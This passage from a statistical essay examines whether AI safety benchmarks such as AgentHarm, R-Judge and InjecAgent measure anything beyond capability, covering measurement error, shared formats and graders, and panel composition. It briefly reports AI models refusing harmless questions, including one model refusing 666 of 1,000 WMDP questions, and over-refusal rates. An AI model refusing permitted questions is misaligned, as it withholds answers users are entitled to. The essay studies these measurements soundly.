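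### The audit's adjusted correlations

Wang and colleagues compared their safety benchmarks with three outside tests, adjusting for capability, which they measured as the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores. They ranked the models on each measure, removed the part of the safety and outside-test ranks that the capability rank predicted, and correlated what was left. Each figure below comes from 19 to 21 models, and a higher score on an outside test always means better or safer behaviour.

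| | Customer-service tasks | Misalignment test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy, adjusted | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

According to the psychologist David Kenny, noise in one predictor biases the estimate for another only if the noisy predictor also correlates with the other and affects the outcome. The bias is a product of the noise, the correlation and the effect, so it disappears if any of them is missing. This rule separates the results in the table that noise in capability might explain from those it can't.

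#### AgentHarm and the jailbreak test

The correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test is by far the largest adjusted value. Capability is almost unrelated to the jailbreak outcome and only weakly related to AgentHarm, whose rank correlation with GPQA is about 0.12 across the 18 models for which Wang and colleagues list both scores. Capability would therefore produce a correlation of only about 0.01 between the two tests. The adjusted value remains 0.72 after correcting for noise, even if we assume the capability score's reliability is as low as 0.50.

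The figure of 0.08 is uncertain because it comes from 21 models. In the expanded panel of 41 models, it was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. But even if capability really correlated at 0.60 with both AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, and the capability score had a reliability of 0.81, the false adjusted correlation would be only about 0.10.

A better explanation is that both tests score compliance with harmful requests, one in agent tasks and the other in chat. When Wang and colleagues gave seven language models neutral descriptions of the tests and asked them to sort them by what they measure, all seven put both under blocking harm. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that two tests of harmful compliance agree across different settings and scoring rules, which Campbell and Fiske would have called convergent validity. The correlation doesn't show that AgentHarm predicts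 other kinds of safety, and AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with the misalignment test is only 0.13.

A general tendency to refuse could also explain the link between the two tests. But across 17 models, AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how often models refused harmless requests that looked dangerous. This is evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out.

The size of the correlation is much less certain than its direction. Resampling whole developers instead of single models gives a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm score, and the estimate ranges from 0.46 to 0.78 depending on the scores assigned to them. The adjusted correlation also varies by jailbreak template, at 0.44, 0.62 and 0.70 for the three templates taken separately.

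#### R-Judge and the customer-service tasks

The adjusted correlation of 0.19 between R-Judge's balanced accuracy and success on customer-service tasks meets all three of Kenny's conditions. Capability correlates at 0.60 with task success. Balanced accuracy correlates at 0.71 with MMLU and 0.49 with GPQA, so it is reasonable to assume a correlation of 0.65 with their average. The unadjusted correlation between balanced accuracy and task success would then be about 0.51. The table shows how this result and the one for the misalignment test change under different reliabilities.

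| Capability adjustment | Customer-service tasks | Misalignment test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | −0.26 |
| Ordinary adjustment | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Corrected, reliability 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Corrected, reliability 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Corrected, reliability 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

If only the choice of questions counts as error, the average of MMLU and GPQA has a reliability of about 0.98, and correcting for this error hardly changes the association with task success. Under the broader definition of error, which earlier gave a reliability of 0.81 for a two-benchmark composite, correction removes almost all of the association, and at a reliability of 0.77 the association reaches zero. The 0.81 figure is based on Ren and colleagues' older models, so it is only a rough guide here.

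The same noise can also hide a relationship, so it doesn't always make a safety benchmark look better than it is. Balanced accuracy rises with capability, while safe behaviour on the misalignment test falls with it, so capability lowers the correlation between them. Adjusting for a noisy capability score removes only part of this effect, and the correlations corrected for noise are higher than the ordinary adjusted correlation.

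None of these corrections matters much next to the sampling error. With 19 models, the 95% interval around the adjusted correlation of 0.19 runs from about −0.30 to 0.60.

Losing this association would not discredit R-Judge, because success at customer service is not a safety outcome. Wang and colleagues included it to check that safety scores don't simply measure how good an agent is at its job. A benchmark of safety judgement might well be unrelated to customer service success after controlling for capability.

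#### R-Judge and the misalignment test

R-Judge's specificity has an adjusted correlation of 0.37 with safe behaviour on the misalignment test. Noise in the capability score can't explain much of this, because specificity correlates at only 0.16 with MMLU and 0.07 with GPQA. The result is fragile for other reasons. A similar estimate fell from 0.41 to 0.23 when Wang and colleagues added five newer models. The result also depends on the R-Judge metric used. On the 18 models with results for every benchmark, the adjusted correlation is 0.41 for specificity but −0.46 for recall, the share of unsafe records that a model catches. A model that readily labels records unsafe gets high recall and low specificity, so the two metrics may reflect the same tendency in opposite directions.

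### Noise is not the same as omission

All these corrections assume that MMLU and GPQA measure the right kind of capability, but with some noise. Neither tests whether a model can plan, use tools or recover from a mistake halfway through a task. An average of the two could be perfectly reliable and still miss these skills, which matter for several of the benchmarks in the audit.

Suppose a safety benchmark and an outcome each correlate at 0.6 with the kind of knowledge that MMLU and GPQA test, and at 0.5 with an unrelated skill at using tools. They share nothing else. Their unadjusted correlation is 0.36 + 0.25, or 0.61. Adjusting for a perfect measure of knowledge removes the 0.36 and leaves an adjusted correlation of 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.36), or 0.39. Correcting for noise doesn't change this result, because the measure has no noise. The false association is much larger than the 0.05 that noise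 produced in the first example at a reliability of 0.97.

*Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (Press, 2025) shows how hard it can be to notice that a control is missing. Press used data from an American survey of 56,705 people to test the deliberately implausible hypothesis that drinking alcohol directly leads people to inhale things like glue and spray paint. After adjusting for 13 characteristics, including age, income, education and health, alcohol use was still significantly associated with all 11 inhalants in the survey. Press suspected that the list had missed something like a thrill-seeking personality. Adding marijuana, hallucinogen and cigarette use as controls weakened every association, and only three remained significant. Those three might also have lost significance if the survey had measured whatever the controls still missed.

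More controls of the same kind might not have helped much, because demographic details carry little information about thrill-seeking. But when Press simulated data in which a single hidden trait lay behind every answer, the false association shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of variables in the regression besides the outcome. Likewise, averaging 12 question-and-answer benchmarks instead of two makes a capability score less noisy, but does not add a skill that none of them tests.

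A researcher can check for this omission by adding a test of agentic ability as a second control. Wang and colleagues tried a benchmark of function calling, in which models write commands for other software, but found in a pilot that scores depended mainly on strict syntax. Their customer-service tasks could serve as a control when the outcome is misalignment or jailbreaking, although with a single run of 40 tasks per model, the control would be noisy.

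An ability missing from the capability score is not a very plausible explanation for the link between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test. It would have to correlate at about 0.85 with both to produce an adjusted correlation of 0.72, and the jailbreak test is a chat test that requires no tools or planning.

### How much the null results can show

Apart from the link between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, none of the adjusted correlations in the audit is statistically significant. This does not show that the other safety scores are redundant once capability is known. Wang and colleagues calculate that with 18 models, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.40. They make the same point about their own results for task success, where resampling developers gives intervals from −0.62 to 0.41 for R-Judge specificity,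 −0.28 to 0.62 for InjecAgent and −0.79 to 0.23 for AgentHarm.

Few useful benchmarks would meet a threshold of 0.62. A safety score with an adjusted correlation of 0.30 would still give a developer information that capability doesn't, but the correlation would go undetected in most panels of this size. According to Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations of latent-variable models, detecting it with 80% probability takes about 80 cases if the control variable is free of noise. If the control overlaps heavily with the predictor, it takes about 180 cases when the control's reliability is 0.8 and about 1,200 when it is 0.4. Ordinary regression appears to need fewer cases as the control gets noisier, but only because it attributes some of capability's influence to the benchmark.

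## Errors that safety and capability scores share

The corrections described so far assume that errors in a safety score are unrelated to errors in a capability score. Benchmarks often violate this assumption, because the two tests may share an answer format, a grader or leaked questions. If a shared feature distorts both scores, their errors are correlated, and correcting for noise can make the estimate less accurate.

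### The extra term

Independent errors leave the covariance of two scores unchanged. Correlated errors add a covariance of their own, which gives Spearman's attenuation formula a second term:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of S × reliability of C) + error r × √[(1 − reliability of S) × (1 − reliability of C)]

Here error r is the correlation between the two errors. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) derives an equivalent formula for laboratory measurements.

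Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, both reliabilities are 0.8 and the errors correlate at 0.6. The observed correlation is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.52, which is close to the true value because the two distortions nearly cancel. Dividing it by 0.8 to correct for noise gives 0.65, which is much further from the true value. The table shows results for other error correlations, with the true correlation still at 0.5.

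| Correlation between errors | Observed correlation | After disattenuation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

In this example, the raw correlation is closer to the true correlation than the corrected one is when the errors correlate above about 0.22. When the two scores are equally reliable, noise pulls the observed correlation towards the correlation between their errors rather than towards zero.

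*Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data* (2007) states that correlated errors raise the observed correlation if they have the same sign as the true correlation, and otherwise lower it. The increase is relative to what independent errors would produce, so the observed correlation can still be below the true one, as in the rows for 0.2 and 0.4. Saccenti and colleagues show that correlated errors can even reverse the sign. With a true correlation of −0.10 and the same reliabilities, an error correlation of 0.6 gives an observed correlation of +0.04.

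### Errors that every rerun repeats

If both reliabilities are 0.97, the second term can't exceed 0.03, but this bound covers only the errors included in the reliability estimates. Estimates from reruns or split halves keep the answer format fixed, so they include its effects in the true score.

Suppose that in each of two tests, 70% of the variance in scores comes from the property it is meant to measure, 20% from skill with multiple-choice questions and 10% from noise. The two properties correlate at 0.5, and that skill is unrelated to both. The scores then correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2, or 0.55.

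| Reliability used in the correction | Resulting correlation |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.55 |
| 0.90, from split halves | 0.61 |
| 0.70, from agreement across formats | 0.79 |

The broader reliability estimate gives the worst answer because it counts the format effect as error. Disattenuation assumes that errors in the two tests are independent, but the tests share the whole format effect.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about Cronbach's alpha, which can overstate reliability when the items' errors are correlated. *Part II*, an article on the uses and misuses of alpha, responds that critics wrongly assume each test has a single reliability. That is a fair defence of alpha, but anyone who counts format as error when estimating reliability must also allow for any format two tests share when correcting the correlation between them.

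Pooling capability benchmarks doesn't remove the error caused by a shared format. If 12 tests like these all measured the same property, averaging them would shrink the noise to under 1% of the variance, but the format's share would rise from 20% to 22%. Saccenti and colleagues found that adding correlated error to simulated chemical data increased the share of variance explained by the first principal component. A strong first component among capability benchmarks may therefore partly reflect a common format.

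### Which way each channel pushes

In the table, "up" means that the error makes the measured correlation more positive, and higher safety scores mean safer behaviour. On a benchmark where safety falls as capability rises, an upward error makes the negative correlation look weaker than it is.

| What the tests share | Effect on the correlation |
|---|---|
| Answer format | Up, if the same models handle the format well on both tests |
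| Grader | Up, if it favours the same models on both tests; down, if the same habit gains credit on one and loses it on the other |
| Failure to follow output instructions | Up, if the safety test counts unreadable answers as unsafe; down, if it counts them as safe |
| Questions seen in training | Up, if some models have seen both tests and others neither |

Most capability benchmarks have an answer key, so a shared grader matters mainly when a language model also grades the capability test or when researchers compare safety tests with one another. A shared grader can lower the correlation between two tests. If it counts hedged answers as refusals, for example, a model that hedges a lot would score higher on a test of refusing harmful requests and lower on a test of answering harmless ones.

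Output instructions can have a large effect. On InjecAgent, for example, more capable models gave more valid responses. The next table uses the 18 models for which Wang and colleagues list both GPQA scores and InjecAgent results under each rule.

| Treatment of invalid InjecAgent responses | Rank correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|
| Count as successful attacks | 0.56 |
| Leave out | 0.30 |
| Count as safe | 0.23 |

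Ren and colleagues' 40% cutoff falls between the first two results, so the scoring rule alone decides whether the correlation looks low.

Refusals can also distort both safety and capability scores. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers on tests with objectively correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge where a low score counts as safe. If a model also refused questions on a medical exam, it would look safer on WMDP and less capable on the exam, which would lower the correlation between safety and capability scores.

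A fault that affects every model equally does no such damage. In the same study, one benchmark's prompt limited answers to a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two. On those questions, 47 of the 53 models scored zero.

Leaked test questions can also lower a correlation. If some models have seen only the capability questions, their extra points add noise to the capability score alone, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The effect on rank correlations may be small. In *The Price of Intelligence*, removing six benchmarks with suspected leaks hardly changed the models' ranking.

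### Format against concept

A method effect is a similarity between scores that comes from how the tests measure rather than what they measure. Desai and colleagues looked for such effects among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They sorted the benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free responses matched to an answer key, and free responses graded by a language model. They then regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept, so a shared format predicted similarity about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

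For example, SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice test of refusal, clustered with other multiple-choice tests instead of the free-response refusal tests. It also correlates at about 0.5 with two reasoning tests. But the item-level analysis shows that the patterns of right and wrong answers still differ. Giving each model separate abilities on SGBench-mcq and the reasoning tests improved predictions by 0.035 and 0.030, compared with an average of 0.012 for two capability benchmarks.

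When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because format and concept almost coincide in these benchmarks. Language models graded every refusal test except SGBench-mcq and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests, so the refusal tests may resemble one another simply because they measure refusal.

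Desai and colleagues also replaced their default grader on four benchmarks, and none of their main results changed by more than 0.06. The findings therefore don't depend on that particular grader. But the same replacement graded all four benchmarks, so this check can't rule out an effect of sharing a grader.

The bias benchmarks provide clearer evidence of method effects because several score race and gender separately. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than gender scores from two different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. If the scores mainly reflected the type of bias, the gender scores would correlate more strongly. A general tendency towards bias can't explain this result, since it would make different benchmarks agree as well.

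Older models' trouble with formatting doesn't seem to explain the format results either. In the comparison between tests graded by a language model and all others, the gap between the format and concept coefficients was larger for newer models (0.84) than for those released before October 2024 (0.43).

Skill with a test format is arguably a capability. If a safety benchmark rewards that skill, critics are right that the benchmark partly measures capability. But sharing a format with capability benchmarks undermines any conclusion about the safety property being tested, such as that more capable models are more truthful. On TruthfulQA, for instance, the truthfulness of written answers correlated far less with capability than multiple-choice scores did.

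### Benchmarks that may have the wrong label

Desai and colleagues used a relabelling statistic to test whether a benchmark belongs with a different concept. The statistic is the benchmark's average absolute correlation with the other concept's benchmarks minus its average absolute correlation with its own concept's benchmarks, so a positive value is evidence for the other label.

| Benchmark | Current label | Alternative | Statistic (95% interval) |
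|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy | Bias | Reasoning | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| DecodingTrust-Fair | Bias | Knowledge | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |

In a typical BBQ question, a model reads that two people often go to the gym together and must choose which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, so it makes sense for BBQ accuracy to correlate with scores on reasoning tests. Similar measurement methods may also contribute to the correlation. BBQ accuracy is the percentage of multiple-choice questions a model gets right, as are scores on several of the reasoning tests, while most of the other bias benchmarks measure differences in how a model treats groups.

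Shared scoring is less likely to explain DecodingTrust-Fair's strong negative correlation with knowledge tests. In this benchmark, models predict from personal details whether someone earns over $50,000, and the score is the gap between groups' predictions, not accuracy. Desai and colleagues suggest that models that know more about real inequalities may produce larger gaps, which would explain the negative correlation.

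The contrasting case was OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal. Its statistics for three capability concepts ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, which strongly favours its current label. However, the other over-refusal tests used the same grader, which may have strengthened OR-Bench's correlations with them.

### One set of answers, two verdicts

R-Judge's official F1 score correlates much more strongly with MMLU than its specificity does, even though both come from the same answers. As with the Brier score, the explanation lies in the formula:

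F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

R-Judge has 301 unsafe and 270 safe records. A program that always answered "unsafe" would be right about all the unsafe records and wrong about all the safe ones, for an F1 of (2 × 301) ÷ (2 × 301 + 270), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

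The next table compares this constant policy with three models. The recall figures, and the F1 scores for Llama and GPT-4.1 nano, were calculated from the published specificity and balanced accuracy.

| | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
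| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

Llama flags almost everything and o3-mini flags only about half of the unsafe records, yet they get the same F1.

The scores depend both on how well a model distinguishes safe records from unsafe ones and on how readily it answers "unsafe". A weak model can get a high specificity by rarely answering "unsafe". Mistral Nemo's specificity is 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the much more capable GPT-4.1. Models that rarely answer "unsafe" do badly on F1, which is lower when a model misses many unsafe records.

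| Metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

A program that always answered "safe" would have perfect specificity, so the low figure for specificity isn't good evidence that R-Judge measures something other than capability. Balanced accuracy is a better measure of the skill R-Judge is meant to test, because a program that always gives the same answer scores 0.50, whichever answer it gives. By that metric, R-Judge tracks capability, at least as MMLU measures it.

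The choice of metric changes the correlation with MMLU more than any plausible correction for reliability does. Split-half reliability is 0.96 for both F1 and MMLU and 0.99 for specificity. After correction, the correlation with MMLU is 0.79 for F1 and 0.16 for specificity. Noise alone could explain this gap only if specificity had a reliability of about 0.04. The gap also remains when any one developer's models are removed, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.82 for F1 and between 0.04 and 0.32 for specificity.

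### Separating method from content

#### Crossing concepts with formats

Campbell and Fiske's solution was to measure every concept with every method. In the example of two multiple-choice tests with a correlation of 0.55, a researcher could add a free-response version of each. If the new versions have the same mix of variance and free-response skill is unrelated to multiple-choice skill, the correlations are:

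| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same property, different formats | 0.70 |
| Different properties, same format | 0.55 |
| Different properties, different formats | 0.35 |

The gap of 0.20 between the last two rows is the format effect. The true correlation comes from the pairs that don't share a format:

true r = √[r(S₁,C₂) × r(S₂,C₁)] ÷ √[r(S₁,S₂) × r(C₁,C₂)]

The subscripts stand for the two formats. Here the result is 0.35 ÷ 0.70, or 0.50, which is correct.

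Under Campbell and Fiske's criteria, as Rönkkö and Cho summarise them, measures of the same property in different formats should correlate more strongly than measures of different properties, whether those share a format or not. The pattern of correlations between properties should also be similar in every format.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied three such criteria to language models playing users with set personalities. It measured six traits in three ways and made 360 comparisons, each with 75 personas. In 99% of comparisons, two measures of the same trait had a correlation significantly above zero. In 79%, that correlation was higher than those between different traits measured in different ways, and in 71% it was higher than those between different traits measured in the same way. Creative imagination met the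 last criterion only 18% of the time. Agreement between two measures of a trait therefore does not by itself show that a method effect is small.

The design needs many models and items that work in both formats. With the correlations above, a study would need about 90 independent models to have an 80% chance of showing that 0.55 is really higher than 0.35. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compared two personality questionnaires and obtained 25 correlations, the largest of them 0.53. None was significant after adjustment for the number of tests.

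#### Using different graders

Researchers can vary the grader without running the models again, by rescoring saved responses. They have two graders score both the safety test and the capability test, then check whether the two tests' scores correlate more strongly when they come from the same grader than when they come from different graders. The difference estimates the effect of sharing a grader, but it misses biases that both graders have. Graders from different developers are therefore a better choice, though they may still share a preference for, say, long answers.

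OpenAI models graded both AgentHarm and the jailbreak test in Wang and colleagues' audit. Replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate graded by Gemini lowered the adjusted correlation between the two tests only from 0.72 to 0.67. The shared grader family therefore explains little of the correlation, even though the replacement also measures something slightly different.

With correct labels for a sample of responses, researchers could check for shared errors more directly by calculating the grader's error for each model on both tests and correlating the errors. Zhu explains that repeated scoring by one grader under one prompt can't isolate that grader's errors, so a study needs either correct labels or more than one grader or prompt.

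#### Correlated errors in a factor model

Factor models usually assume that the parts of test scores that the common factors don't explain are uncorrelated. A researcher can relax this assumption by adding a correlated-error term for each pair of tests that share a format or grader. The model then estimates the error correlations together with the correlation between the safety and capability factors.

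Distinguishing a shared format from a shared property requires several tests of each concept, some of which must use different methods. If every test is multiple choice, researchers can't separate the two, however many AI models they test. Testing two concepts in two formats each is enough to estimate the correlation between the factors that represent those concepts. Estimating each error term separately takes three formats, unless the researcher assumes that some of the tests measure their concept equally well.

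The model must also allow some benchmarks to depend on more than one factor. BBQ accuracy, for example, probably reflects both bias and reasoning. Rönkkö and Cho warn that forcing such measures to depend on a single factor can inflate the correlation between factors, which would make safety look more like capability than it is.

Most agent-safety panels are too small to fit a statistical model with this many parameters. Wang and colleagues had only five scores for 18 AI models, and a parallel analysis of the ranks didn't support even one factor.

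## How the choice of models limits what a corrected correlation shows

A benchmark's reliability and its correlation with capability both depend on the set of models tested. Even after correction for noise, the correlation depends on how much the models differ, how closely related they are and how their developers trained them.

### A narrower range of models

Suppose a capability test has a reliability of 0.95 on a broad panel of weak and strong models, whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The observed variance is 400, and errors account for 5% of it, so the error variance is 20. Now a researcher gives the same test to a panel of frontier models whose scores have a standard deviation of only 6 points. The observed variance is 36. If the test is as noisy as before, errors still account for 20 of that:

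reliability = (36 − 20) ÷ 36 = 0.44

This effect is called range restriction. Wang and colleagues' audit contains a milder case. GPQA's reliability was about 0.97 across their panel. They list developers' own GPQA figures for 18 models, and the top five range from 59.1% to 77.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points. With a standard error of about 3.3 points, GPQA's reliability among those five is only about 0.75.

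Researchers shouldn't use a reliability from one panel of models to correct a correlation from another. Suppose a safety score and a capability score each have a reliability of 0.44 among frontier models and correlate at 0.40. Correcting with those reliabilities gives a correlation of about 0.91. Using a reliability of 0.95 from a broader panel gives 0.42, which would make a benchmark that measures little besides capability look distinct from it. Borrowing the error variance from the broader panel is safer, although error variance shrinks as scores approach 100%.

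Range restriction also lowers the true correlation, and correcting for noise can't undo that. Suppose that on the broad panel the true safety and capability scores each have a variance of 380 and correlate at 0.90. Capability predicts 308 of the 380 units of true safety variance, and the other 72 are equation error. Among the frontier models, true capability has a variance of only 16. The same regression line predicts only 13 units of true safety variance there, but the equation error is still 72.

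| | Broad panel | Frontier panel |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the capability score | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Reliability of the safety score | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Observed correlation | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Corrected with the panel's own reliabilities | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Corrected with the broad panel's reliabilities | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The correlations of 0.90 and 0.39 are both correct for their panels. The first is relevant to whether safety scores rise as models go from weak to strong. The second is relevant to a developer choosing between frontier models, for whom the benchmark is far from redundant. The scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 8.5 points in both panels, so it is easier to compare across studies than the correlation is.

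If the line and the scatter really are the same in both panels, a standard formula recovers the broad panel's correlation from the narrow one's:

broad r = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the true correlation in the narrow panel, and u is the standard deviation of true capability in the broad panel divided by that in the narrow one. In the example, u is 4.87, and the formula turns 0.39 back into 0.90. But developers may train frontier models quite differently from small ones, and then the same line would not fit both.

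Ren and colleagues used a broad panel, so their high correlations could be much lower among models of similar strength.

### Correlations that change as the panel grows

Correlations can differ by chance even between two panels that cover the same range. The audit has several examples, because Wang and colleagues kept adding models.

| Pair of scores | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
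| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| Capability and the misalignment test | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Capability and the jailbreak test | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

With seven models, judging safe records correctly seemed to trade off against refusing harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With nine, R-Judge's specificity seemed to measure capability (a correlation of 0.85). Neither result held up, but correcting for noise with the audit's split-half reliabilities would have made both look slightly stronger, at −0.66 and 0.87.

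Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The near-zero correlation for all 18 is also unstable, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which developer is left out.

When the true correlation is near zero, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 1 ÷ √(n − 1), or 0.41 for seven models and 0.16 for 40. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of 0.27 for its 15 models and cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models with a range of performance. Ten is a low minimum, because the standard error is still 0.33. A wide range of performance also tends to raise the correlation, so this advice suits general comparisons of benchmarks better than comparisons of frontier models.

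The change in the misalignment correlation, from −0.44 to −0.16, is harder to interpret because its 95% interval runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so there may have been no real change. The 19 added models had a correlation of +0.07 on their own, which might suggest that newer models behave differently. A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the change, since the median correlation was −0.17 when Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the larger panel with the original mix.

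### Related models are not independent observations

Models from one developer often share training data, architecture and safety training. If a developer changes how it trains models to refuse requests, the change may affect the scores of every model it releases that year. Treating those models as independent evidence counts one decision several times.

Suppose a panel contains 20 models from each of two developers, and one developer's models average 20 points higher on both safety and capability. Among each developer's models, the two scores are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between developers adds 100 to the covariance and to each variance, while differences within developers add 25 to each variance but nothing to the covariance. The correlation across all 40 models is therefore 100 ÷ 125, or 0.80. It is based on a single comparison between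 two developers, and correcting for noise would not reveal that.

In the audit's larger panel, six developers had at least four models each. The table gives the rank correlation between capability and safety across each developer's models.

| Developer | Models | Misalignment test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
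| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

More capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to be safer on both tests, while the opposite was true for Google, Meta and Mistral. Chance could explain any one of these figures. If two scores are unrelated, they will rank four models in exactly opposite order one time in 24, so even Mistral's correlation of −1.00 is weak evidence. But if the differences are real, a single correlation for the whole panel would describe these developers poorly.

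A rough formula gives the number of independent models that would carry as much information about the correlation:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × F(S) × F(C))

Here m is the number of models per family, and F(S) and F(C) are the shares of the variance in safety and capability scores that lie between families. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* come from nine families, an average of 2.9 each. If both shares were 0.7, the 26 models would provide only as much information as 13 or 14 independent ones. The 95% interval around TruthfulQA's raw correlation of 0.812 would then widen from 0.62–0.91 to about 0.48–0.94. The loss of precision may be smaller in practice, because the eight sizes of Qwen-1.5 differ a lot in capability.

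Resampling whole families or developers instead of single models makes the interval reflect this dependence. Desai and colleagues resample by family for their correlations between benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues resample by developer for some of theirs. With only eight or nine groups, though, such intervals are rough.

Models from different developers may not be fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both miss a multiple-choice question. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, but also between more accurate models. An unlucky choice of questions could therefore lower the scores of several frontier models together.

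### A shared cause

Ren and colleagues write that a high correlation indicates that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". But two different properties can rise together because something else drives both. The objection runs as follows:

1. Newer models tend to be more capable, because developers train them with more compute and better methods.
2. Newer models also tend to get more safety training.
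3. Safety training raises scores on a safety benchmark even if it leaves capability unchanged.
4. Safety and capability scores will therefore correlate across models of different ages, even if neither property affects the other.
5. So a high correlation, even a corrected correlation of 1, does not show that the two benchmarks measure the same property.

The first premise is well supported. In the data for *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. In *One Capability or Many?*, release date accounted for about half the variance in the main capability factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicted, the main factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

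The second premise is plausible, but how well it holds varies by developer and by type of safety. If safety training had risen steadily with capability everywhere, the misalignment test should have correlated positively with capability, but the correlation was negative in both panels.

The third premise is doubtful for some of the benchmarks with the highest correlations. Developers usually do most of their safety training while turning a base model into a chat assistant, but ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with capability at about 0.70 among base models. Shared safety training is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for those correlations, though it might help explain why the correlations were higher among chat models. The high correlation between ETHICS and training compute doesn't help decide this, because compute also tends to rise over time.

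If release date were the only link between safety and capability, their correlation would be roughly the product of their separate correlations with date. In that case, it could not exceed 0.88 in the first of Zhu's datasets or 0.71 in the second. Other shared causes, such as a developer's budget, could raise it, but for the true correlation to be 1, the shared causes together would have to account for all the variation in both scores.

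Adjusting for release date could hide a real effect of capability on safety because, as Zhu points out, the part of capability that rises with release date includes real progress. Comparing different sizes of one model from the same generation is more informative, because their safety training is likely to be similar. If their safety scores still rise with size, differences in release date can't be the reason.

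#### What the objection leaves standing

Critics of a benchmark can accept the whole objection and still say that the benchmark shows no progress beyond scaling. If true safety and capability scores correlate at 1, a model's true capability score predicts its true safety score exactly. Whatever the reason for the correlation, no model in the panel is then safer than its capability would suggest, and a developer can't use the scores to show that its safety work achieved more than its rivals' did.

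This reply is sound for the models in the panel, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that scaling alone will keep raising safety scores. If safety training caused the rise, scores would stop improving when developers stopped that training, even if capability kept growing. The reply also doesn't rule out that a future model will depart from the pattern.

Suppose 20 models' scores on a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark are perfectly correlated, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each. A researcher gives a copy of each model extra safety training, which raises the copy's safety score by 20 points without changing its capability score. Across all 40 models, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71, although the benchmarks haven't changed. The original correlation was high only because no one had varied safety training separately from capability. A researcher who wanted a low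 correlation with capability could get one by choosing more models with unusual safety training.

### True scores are not the property of interest

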